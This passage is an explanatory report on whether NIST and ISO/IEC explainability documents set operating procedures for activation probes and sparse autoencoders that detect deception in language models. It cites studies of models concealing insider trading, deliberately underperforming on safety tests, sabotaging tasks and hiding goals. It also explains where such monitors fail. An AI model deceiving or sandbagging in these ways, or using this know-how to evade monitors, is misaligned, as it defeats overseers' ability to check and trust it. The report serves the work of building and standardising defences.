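# What ISO/IEC and NIST explainability standards say about probes and sparse autoencoders

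## What are these documents, and which tools are in question?

Explainability standards describe how people can understand why an AI system behaves as it does. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes four properties that an explainable system should have. In 2025, ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write many computing standards together, published technical specification TS 6254. Both documents cover AI systems in general rather than any one kind of model.

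Safety researchers have developed tools that examine a language model's internal activity instead of its answers. One is the probe, a small classifier that looks for a chosen property such as deception. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the activity down into many simpler parts. Probes have begun to move beyond research. Google's researchers designed theirs for deployed models, as the title of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) indicates. If a developer tells a regulator that a probe found no sign of deception in its model, the regulator has to decide how much weight to give that result. That depends partly on whether anyone has set a standard procedure for running such a tool.

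### The bodies

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and works mainly on measurement. Phillips and colleagues call it "a metrology institute" and offer their principles as a roadmap for future measurement work. Under these principles, a system should give correct reasons for what it does, in a form its audience understands, and should stay within the limits of its design.

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are both based in Geneva. Their members are national standards organisations, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain. Both bodies cover computing, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1, which has a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42. SC 42 dates from 2017 and first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ANSI provides its secretariat. ISO and IEC work on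 the basis of "one country one vote", according to a slide presentation by SC 42's chair.

SC 42 writes AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees on theirs. ISO's list of committees with access to SC 42's papers includes groups on nuclear power instruments, lifts and cinematography. A text that has to serve all of them tends to be general, so it may not include instructions on a research tool.

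Two projects that matter for explainability date from SC 42's October 2020 meeting. The subcommittee approved a plan for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI, and agreed to put to a vote a new project called "Objectives and methods for explainability of ML models and AI systems". Nearly five years later, the second project became TS 6254, which ISO sells for 204 Swiss francs.

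### Reports, specifications and standards

These documents differ in what they allow a company to claim, although people tend to call them all "standards". Much of the difference depends on the word "shall". The ninth edition of ISO/IEC's drafting rules, *Directives, Part 2* (2021), defines a requirement as a provision with "objectively verifiable criteria", from which no deviation is permitted if conformity with the document is to be claimed. Drafters write requirements with "shall" or, in test procedures, as plain commands. A recommendation uses "should" and marks one course of action as particularly suitable without excluding others, so an organisation could ignore every "should" in a document and still claim conformity.

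The same rules allow only requirements that someone can verify. A drafter may not write that a product shall be "sufficiently strong", because that is subjective. "The probe shall be accurate enough" would fail for the same reason. "The probe shall raise a false alarm on no more than 1% of the control data" might pass, provided the document also specified the control data, meaning ordinary inputs without the property the probe looks for.

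The table sets out the types of document, following the ISO/IEC drafting rules and NIST's own description of its publications.

| Document | Purpose | May it contain requirements? | Can an organisation claim to conform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST interagency or internal report (IR) | Results of NIST projects, including work for outside sponsors | ISO/IEC rules do not apply; NIST has a separate series for federal standards | Not in any formal sense |
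| ISO/IEC technical report (TR) | Surveys, data, the state of the art | No, and no recommendations either | No |
| ISO/IEC technical specification (TS) | A subject not ready for an International Standard | Yes | Only if the text has requirements |
| International Standard | Agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics | Yes | Only if the text has requirements |
| Management-system standard | An International Standard on how an organisation runs itself | Yes | Yes, as regards its management |

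TS 6254 is a technical specification, which ISO/IEC publish when an International Standard may eventually be possible but support is insufficient, consensus is in doubt, or the subject is still under technical development. They allow competing specifications on the same subject. The document type doesn't determine whether anyone can conform to TS 6254, so that has to be checked in the text. In their catalogue, ISO/IEC describe it as covering approaches and methods that "can be used", with guidance on where they apply, which suggests that it contains few or no requirements.

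An International Standard does not necessarily contain requirements. ISO's International Standards include guideline standards as well as test methods, codes of practice and management-system standards.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for AI. ISO/IEC's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021) prescribes identical clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions for all such standards. Conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence about a company's policies, responsibilities and internal reviews, all of which an auditor could in principle confirm without looking at how an engineer set up a particular probe.

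NIST publishes its official federal standards in a series called Federal Information Processing Standards. It published the four principles as number 8312 in its interagency series, which it also uses for results "of transitory or limited interest". A company may well say that it follows the principles, but Phillips and colleagues wrote them as a proposal for discussion and measurement and included no test of conformity.

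The ISO/IEC documents are not binding by themselves, but a law or contract can make one binding by referring to it. The drafting rules allow for the maker, the customer or an independent body to then check conformity.

The kind of document closest to an operating procedure is the test method. ISO/IEC's drafting rules give the example of ISO 1875, a method for determining how much of a plasticised cellulose acetate dissolves in ethyl ether. A customer can order "ISO 1875-A" and the laboratory knows to use procedure A. The rules devote a clause to test methods, with headings for apparatus, materials and the test report. This format is long established, but it is an open question whether anyone has used it for the tools that read a model's internals.

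### Probes

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, roughly words or parts of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token. That list is the activation. A linear probe takes the activation $a_t$ of token $t$ at one chosen layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1:

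$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. To train the probe, a researcher collects texts labelled, say, honest or deceptive, records the model's activations on them, and uses an algorithm to find the weights that best separate the two groups. This is logistic regression, and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines the linear probe as a logistic regression at a single layer and token.

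Most texts contain many tokens, but the operator usually wants one verdict on the whole text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to produce one: averaging over tokens, taking the highest score, using only the last token, and computing a weighted average. One variant, the attention probe, learns the weights from the data.

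The names of these options are not fully settled. For "max", McKenzie and colleagues score each token separately and take the highest score. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), "max" means taking the largest value in each position of the activations across all tokens, then scoring the resulting list. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe has weights (1, −1) and $b = 0$. The tokens score 3 and −3 before the sigmoid, so the highest score is 3, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.95. Combining the activations first gives (3, 3), which scores 0, and the sigmoid turns that into 0.5. With an alarm level of 0.9, two operators could both run a linear probe with "max" on the same text and only one would raise an alarm.

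The last part of a probe is its threshold, the combined score at which it flags a text. A common way to choose the threshold is to fix the share of false alarms one will accept on control data. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where the text points to a risk of significant harm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model they used as a monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither was adequate as the sole safeguard where false alarms affect users directly. Because the probe reuses activations that the model already computes, it needed about a millionth of the compute of monitors with comparable performance. They also found that the scores were imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the property is present.

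### Sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a property that its maker chose in advance, while a sparse autoencoder is trained without any such choice. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders are used because single units in a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The hope is that an activation is a sum of a few simpler components from a long list, and that training can recover the list.

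The network has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{e}\,a + b_{e}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{d}\,z + b_{d}$$

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ come from training, which tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

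$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the sizes of all the numbers in $z$, which penalizes the network for every ingredient it uses, so it learns to leave most of them at zero. The setting $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. With too little sparsity the ingredients stay mixed together, and with too much the network loses information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) places the most interpretable results in between. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, describes a version without the penalty that keeps the $K$ largest numbers in $z$ and sets the rest to zero.

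Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in activation space, and each number in $z$ is the amount of one direction that goes into the rebuilt activation. These learned directions are called latents. Many papers call them "features", which can be confusing because ISO/IEC define that word differently in their AI vocabulary.

Training produces each latent as an unlabeled column of numbers. Because there are so many latents, researchers usually use another language model to work out what each one represents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common method. The language model receives examples of text that activated the latent and writes a description of it. Using only that description, the model then predicts which of a set of new texts will activate the latent. The description's score is the share of correct predictions, so 80 correct predictions out of 100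 give a score of 0.8.

That score measures only how well a description predicts when a latent is active, and a latent can be active without having much effect on the model's answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) explains an activation entirely through the labels of its latents, so a wrong label ends up in every explanation that uses it.

### Why an operating procedure matters

An operating procedure is a set of written steps and limits for running a tool so that two competent operators get comparable results. American evidence law shows why outsiders care about having one. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court gave federal judges factors to consider when an expert relies on a scientific technique. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) lists four: whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer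 reviewed or published, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether standards exist for controlling its operation. The Court also mentioned general acceptance. The inquiry is flexible and the list is not exhaustive, so a judge may admit a technique that has no such standards, though their absence counts against it.

The factor about standards also supports the one about error rates. An error rate describes a technique as it was run, so it may no longer apply if the next operator changes the settings. For probes, one such setting is the layer. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near 50%, or chance, in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers at more than 90% for the best models, and fell slightly towards the final layers. An operator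 who is free to choose the layer can make a good detector look useless, or can try every layer and report the one that happened to do well.

The question is whether the NIST and ISO/IEC explainability documents contain standards, in the Court's sense, for these two tools. A requirement ("shall") on how to choose the layer, the control data or the threshold would count, and a recommendation ("should") would have some value. A general requirement that explanations be accurate would not be enough, because two operators could both accept it and still read different layers.

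## What would an operating procedure for a probe or a sparse autoencoder have to fix?

An operator makes many choices besides the layer, including the training texts beforehand and the alarm level afterwards. Researchers have measured how much several of these choices change the result, so it is possible to say fairly concretely what an operating procedure would have to settle.

### Running a probe

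In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a deception probe whose training method later researchers have reused. The operator takes simple factual statements and feeds each one to the model twice as if it were the model's own answer, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The operator then fits a linear probe that separates the two sets of activations. Since the statement is the same both times, the probe has to rely on whatever the instruction changed inside the model. Apollo tested the probe on situations very unlike its training data, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

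According to Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, the probe told honest from deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. It caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen honest one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{deceptive}} > s_{\text{honest}})$$

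A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Later results are less uniform. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the same pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets. They got 0.518 for deliberate underperformance, where Apollo's figure was above 0.96, and 0.374 on a dataset where models under pressure contradict facts they know. A score of 0.374 means that honest answers tended to score higher than lies. So a regulator who hears only that a developer used "an Apollo-style probe" learns very little about how good the detector is.

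**Access to activations.** Seth and Sankarapu note that independent evaluators under current regulation lack the weights, activations and held-out test data that Apollo's result required. An evaluator who does get access still has to extract the same numbers as the developer, and rounding can vary with numerical precision and with how many texts the computer processes at once (the batch size). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) covers three levels of precision and three batch sizes. At 32-bit precision, runs of the Llama and Qwen models were identical to the last bit at all three batch sizes. For those models, a procedure that specified the precision would remove one source of disagreement.

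Training data mattered more than any other choice that Natarajan and colleagues compared. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the factual statements for 2.5%. The same experiment on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0% and 4.5%. Replacing the general honesty instruction with one about lying under pressure raised the score of 0.374 to 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations evidently contained the information, and whether a probe detected it depended on the training examples. A procedure would have to specify the instructions word for word, or at least a method for choosing them.

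The procedure would also have to define the property it measures. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the label "deception" and look for statements that the model believes to be false, which excludes true but misleading statements. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and their best probe detected sabotage by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.987. The best language model that monitored only the agents' visible actions reached 0.977. This supports Apollo's broader claim that a probe can work far from its training data, though the probe needed a much larger and more varied training set.

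**Layer.** Natarajan and colleagues found that the layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in their experiment, but they compared just three layers (20, 25 and 31). Boxo and colleagues found near-chance accuracy in early layers. The choice of layer therefore probably matters little among sensible candidates, but a great deal if an operator picks a bad one. A procedure may only need to fix a range of layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six, spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth.

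An operating procedure would have to fix which tokens the probe reads. Natarajan and colleagues left out the last five tokens of each training statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the reply themselves, and subtract the probe's score after "No" from its score after "Yes". In long agent episodes, general questions caused false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

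The operator then combines the token scores, and "the average" can mean two things. Suppose two tokens score 6 and −2 before the sigmoid. Averaging first gives 2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88. Applying the sigmoid to each score and then averaging gives 0.56. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) averages the activations over the whole response before scoring them, which corresponds to the first calculation.

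**Control data and threshold.** *Beyond Liars' Bench* also uses a default threshold of 0.5, whereas Apollo chose the threshold that gave 1% false alarms on control responses. Two operators with identical probes could therefore flag different texts. The 1% also depends on what the control data contain. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of Apollo's type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, so if an operator leaves fiction out of the control data, the false-alarm rate will look lower than it would be on texts that include fiction. The number of control texts matters because a probe with a true false-alarm rate of 1% flags 10 of 1,000 on average, but could easily flag anywhere from about 4 to 16.

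**Error rates.** AUROC involves no threshold, so it cannot replace miss and false-alarm rates. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) gives an example from Apollo's results, where the AUROC against control responses was above 0.998 but the 1% threshold missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues report both rates for a test in which two models deny having the same hidden goal and only one is lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

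The usefulness of such rates depends on how common deception is. If 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1% will raise about 109 alarms, of which fewer than 10 are real. If a procedure required both error rates but not the expected share of deceptive answers, a regulator could not tell how likely an alarm was to be real.

**Causal check.** A probe can find information that the model never uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a test called amnesic probing. The operator removes the probe's direction $w$ from the activation $a$,

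$$\tilde{a} = a - \frac{a \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and lets the model continue from $\tilde{a}$. If its behaviour changes, the model was probably using the information. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. That is a real possibility with deception: Boxo and colleagues found about 20 separate directions that encode it in one model and nearly 100 in others.

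A procedure would have to specify which claims require a causal check, because not every use of a probe needs one. Barez and colleagues accept that an alarm can be useful without proof of causation, and they cite a simple probe that detected models with hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour at an AUROC above 0.99. However, they list judging a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses. A developer who tells a regulator that its model has no deceptive intent makes a much stronger claim than one who says its alarm works.

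**Validation after an update.** Developers often update a model without changing the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes for four safety-related properties on updated models. After fine-tuning (further training on new data), AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), it fell by that much in only 0.8 to 3.3% of cases.

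These figures understate the problem, because AUROC can stay the same while the threshold fails. If an update adds the same amount to every score, deceptive answers still outrank honest ones as often as before, but more honest answers cross the threshold. In the worst of the 18 cases in Shire and Kim's main set, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any case where the threshold failed this badly, and all 18 cases would have met Duan's criteria. In all nine cases of Shire and Kim's first phase, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. A procedure should have operators measure the false-alarm rate again after each update, since a new AUROC measurement may not reveal that the threshold has failed.

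### Training and reading a sparse autoencoder

The questions about access, layer and updates also apply to sparse autoencoders. But an operator who builds one has more to decide and has no labelled answers to check the result against.

The procedure would have to specify the training data, including whether to use the first token of each text. In many language models a few activations are enormous, and in some models these occur mainly at the first position. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction carried 97% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's activations, but only 3% when the first position was excluded. In Qwen 2.5 7B the share was 99.7% even without it. An autoencoder can get an excellent reconstruction score by reconstructing that one direction. The paper's Qwen autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed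 33% of the variation outside that direction.

The procedure would have to fix a sparse autoencoder's dictionary size and sparsity level. The dictionary is the full set of latents, and its size affects what each latent means. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent for "bank" splits in a larger dictionary into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Two auditors using dictionaries of different sizes may therefore share no latent for the concept they are looking for.

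In autoencoders that keep only the $K$ largest latent activations, $K$ is the sparsity level. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that respond to a text also respond to a paraphrase of it. Raising $K$ from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction, but rarely active latents responded to the paraphrase only 49.7% of the time, down from 64.5%. An operator who tunes $K$ for the best reconstruction could therefore get latents that miss more cases.

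An operating procedure would have to fix the **random seed**, the number that determines the random weights training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much depends on the seed by training two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

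Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). By this measure the two runs shared 42% of their latents. For autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the share was 30%. They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run were not shared with any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher values of $K$ reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

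In an audit, a search for a latent that represents deception might succeed with one seed and fail with another, even if the auditor makes no mistakes.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Removing the latents that rarely reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group these latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run. This suggests that seeds mostly affect less important latents.

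Delisle and Tan found a serious exception among the latents that matter most, which they ranked by how much the model's predictions worsened without each one. In five models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random. This happened because the dominant direction described above was split among different latents in each run. When they removed that direction before training, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose to between 73 and 99.5% in the affected models. The share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68%, so operators can correct part of the instability, but much of it remains.

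These percentages are not directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched decoder directions only. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of agreement. A procedure that required "stability across seeds" without naming the measure would let an operator pick whichever one showed the highest agreement.

A latent with a high-scoring label may not reappear in another training run. One latent in the study by Paulo and Belrose responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent matched to it in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose tested each label on 100 texts that activated the latent and 100 that did not. A procedure would have to fix how many texts of each kind to use and which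 language model writes the labels.

Autoencoders can also get high label scores when parts of them are barely trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept some parts of autoencoders at, or close to, their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on tests of how precisely single latents match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. An operator who reports a label score of 0.87 without such a baseline has not shown that the autoencoder learned anything in training.

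A latent may have a sensible label and still stay inactive on inputs where it should activate. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S which stays inactive on "short" because a more specific latent for that word activates instead. They recommend comparing the latent with a linear probe for the same concept and looking for inputs that only the probe detects. This check matters most when someone wants to report that a property is absent, because the inactive latent is then the only evidence. To test the latent's causal role, they also suggest switching it off, activating it alone, and checking whether its effects are limited to the concept in the label.

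### How much agreement is enough?

Even a detailed procedure will not make two runs identical, so it needs a limit on how far they may differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) is the most careful work on this, but it studies circuit discovery, not probes or sparse autoencoders. Circuit discovery looks for the small set of connections inside a model that carries out a particular task. The paper uses three simple language tasks, such as choosing the right verb form, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

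Their main test was the bootstrap. From the original examples they drew 100 new datasets at random, allowing repeats, and ran the entire search again on each. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The average Jaccard index was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Rewording the prompts had a smaller effect, with an average of 0.799. Changing the method could reduce the overlap far more. In one case, a circuit of nine connections had an index of 0.071 with the typical circuit of six, which means they shared one connection.

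Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They stress that the figure is tentative, and their own average falls well short of it. The threshold does not transfer directly to probes or sparse autoencoders, which do not produce circuits, but the resampling method does. An operator could refit a probe on 100 resampled training sets and report the spread of its error rates, which would take little compute because a linear probe is small. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor for each sparse autoencoder, so 100 runs would occupy that processor for 50 days. A realistic procedure for sparse autoencoders might have to use only a handful of seeds.

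### The checklist

The choices above reduce to fourteen items. To settle an item, a document would have to give a value, limit or method that someone else could verify. Whether any NIST or ISO/IEC text does this is a separate question, as is the merit of the guidelines researchers have proposed.

| No. | Item | Tool | What the procedure has to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to activations | Both | Who gets access; model version, numerical precision and batch size |
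| 2 | Training data | Both | Probe: definition of the property, labels, exact instructions. Autoencoder: texts, number of tokens, treatment of the first token |
| 3 | Layer | Both | A layer or range, chosen before anyone sees the test results |
| 4 | Tokens | Probe | Which tokens to read, any added question, and how to combine the scores |
| 5 | Control data | Probe | Kinds and number of ordinary texts, including difficult ones such as fiction |
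| 6 | Threshold | Probe | The accepted false-alarm rate and the data used to set it |
| 7 | Error rates | Probe | Missed cases and false alarms for each test set, with their uncertainty and the expected share of real cases |
| 8 | Causal check | Both | Which claims need one, and which test to use |
| 9 | Validation after an update | Both | Which updates trigger it, and what to measure again |
| 10 | Dictionary size and sparsity level | Autoencoder | Number of latents, number active at once, and the rule that selects them |
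| 11 | Seeds and repeat runs | Both | Number of runs, measure of agreement, and lowest acceptable value |
| 12 | Labelling | Autoencoder | The model that writes the labels, the number of test texts, and the lowest acceptable score |
| 13 | Test for missed cases | Autoencoder | Comparison with a probe for the same concept, and with paraphrased texts |
| 14 | Random baseline | Autoencoder | The type of partly random autoencoder, and the margin by which the trained one must beat it |

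## What do NIST's four principles of explainable AI ask for?

Phillips and colleagues call their four principles "explanation", "meaningful", "explanation accuracy" and "knowledge limits". These are too general to settle any item on the checklist. But the report also surveys explanation methods and ways to test them, so it could contain more specific instructions later.

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) first published the principles in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*. In NIST's announcement of the draft, Phillips said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability." NIST accepted comments until 15 October 2020, held an online workshop in January 2021 (*NIST Explainable AI Workshop Summary*, 2022), and published the final report that September.

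Phillips and colleagues also limit the scope of the final report, writing that their focus "is not algorithmic methods or computations themselves" and that the principles do not pertain to a system's use during deployment. They organised the principles around the people who receive explanations. An operator of a probe, by contrast, mostly has to make decisions about computations, often for a model already in use.

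### The principles in their own terms

A system meets the explanation principle if it delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. An output may be a decision, such as a refused loan, or an action, such as a self-driving car's route. The process includes the system's design, documentation and data. Phillips and colleagues deliberately chose a broad definition with no measure of quality, so an explanation can meet this principle even if it is wrong, uninformative or impossible to follow.

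A system meets the meaningful principle if the intended recipient understands the explanation. An engineer debugging a system may want a long technical account of its internal steps, while people in the path of a tornado need a few words. Phillips and colleagues treat a US weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", as both an instruction and a minimal explanation. They do not prescribe a way to measure understanding because they think any measurement must be adapted to the audience.

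Explanation accuracy means that an explanation correctly reflects the reason for an output or the system's process. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, whether the system's judgment was right. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but tells the applicant that their income was too low. The explanation would be false even if the refusal was sensible. Phillips and colleagues also accept that a simple explanation leaves things out, as when a neuroscientist gives a student less detail than they would give a colleague. They therefore allow "flexibility in explanation accuracy metrics" and set neither a metric nor a minimum score.

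Under the knowledge limits principle, a system operates only in the conditions it was built for and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program should answer that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the program should report that instead of guessing the species. The second case depends on "an internal confidence threshold", but they don't give a value for it or a method for choosing one.

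### The survey of methods

Phillips and colleagues divide methods into models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees, and post hoc explanations, which come from analysing a trained model. A post hoc explanation can be local, covering one or a few decisions, or global, covering the whole model.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explainer) is a common local method. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple model to those answers. The simple model's weights indicate which parts of the input affected the answers for inputs close to the original. For pictures, LIME makes the altered copies by blacking out patches.

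SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, treating the parts of the input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Suppose a loan model gives a typical applicant a score of 50. Entering one applicant's income raises the score to 70, entering only their debts lowers it to 40, and entering both gives 65. Income adds 20 points if it is entered first and 25 if it is entered second, so its share is the average, 22.5. The share for debts, calculated the same way, is −7.5. The two shares add up to 15, the difference between this applicant's score and the typical applicant's.

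A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as a slightly higher income. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the classification. An auditor could use any of these methods to investigate which words of a prompt influenced an answer. The methods don't show whether the model's activations represent deception, which is the kind of question people use probes to investigate.

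### TCAV is a kind of probe

The survey includes one method that trains a classifier on activations, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) to measure, for example, how much an image classifier relies on stripes when it recognises a zebra.

The analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped textures, and random pictures without it. They run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier on those activations to separate the sets. So far, the steps are the same as for a linear probe, except that the concept is stripes instead of deception.

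The classifier draws its boundary where $w \cdot a + b = 0$. For any two activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ on that boundary, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$w \cdot (a_1 - a_2) = 0$$

so the list of weights $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary. Kim and colleagues define the concept activation vector as exactly this perpendicular direction, which they scale to length 1:

$$v_C = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

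A concept activation vector is the weights of a linear probe, rescaled to length 1. If the weights are (3, 4), their length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives the concept activation vector (0.6, 0.8).

TCAV then uses the vector differently from a monitoring probe. Instead of estimating whether the concept is present, Kim and colleagues calculate whether a small push towards it would raise the network's score $h_k$ for a class $k$, such as "zebra":

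$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v_C$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k(a)$ gives how strongly the class score responds to each number in the activation. With a gradient of (2, −1) and the vector above, $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activation slightly towards stripes would make "zebra" more likely for that picture. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. It partly tests whether the concept has a causal effect on the class score, but it covers only very small changes and ignores how large the effect is.

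Kim and colleagues also noticed that even random pictures produce a concept activation vector, though a meaningless one. They therefore trained the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5 in a statistical test. In one layer, this removed a spurious result that "dotted" was important for zebras. They also measured the classifiers' accuracy at each layer on pictures held out of training. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colours, but rose in the later layers for more abstract concepts, such as objects.

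They also tested TCAV on a task where they could check its results. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the captions were wrong. By testing each network on pictures without captions, they could infer whether it had relied on the picture or the caption, and TCAV's scores closely matched these findings. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for the same task correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

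By 2017 the inventors of TCAV had published several parts of an operating procedure, including the number of repeat runs and a test for discarding meaningless results. Phillips and colleagues describe the method in three sentences. They explain that it represents a network's state through human-friendly concepts, and that researchers have applied it to image classifiers with concepts such as colour. They do not mention the linear classifier, the layer, the random pictures, the repeat runs or the statistical test. They also cite the wrong paper for TCAV, a 2017 paper by Zintgraf and colleagues on a different method called prediction difference analysis, and leave the paper by Kim and colleagues out of the reference list. An operator who wanted to run a probe could learn the name of a suitable method from the NIST report, but would have to look elsewhere for the instructions and the correct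 reference.

### Testing whether an explanation is accurate

Phillips and colleagues come closest to a test procedure in their section on evaluating explanation accuracy, which describes about a dozen studies. Many of the tests are for saliency maps and other explanations that rank parts of the input.

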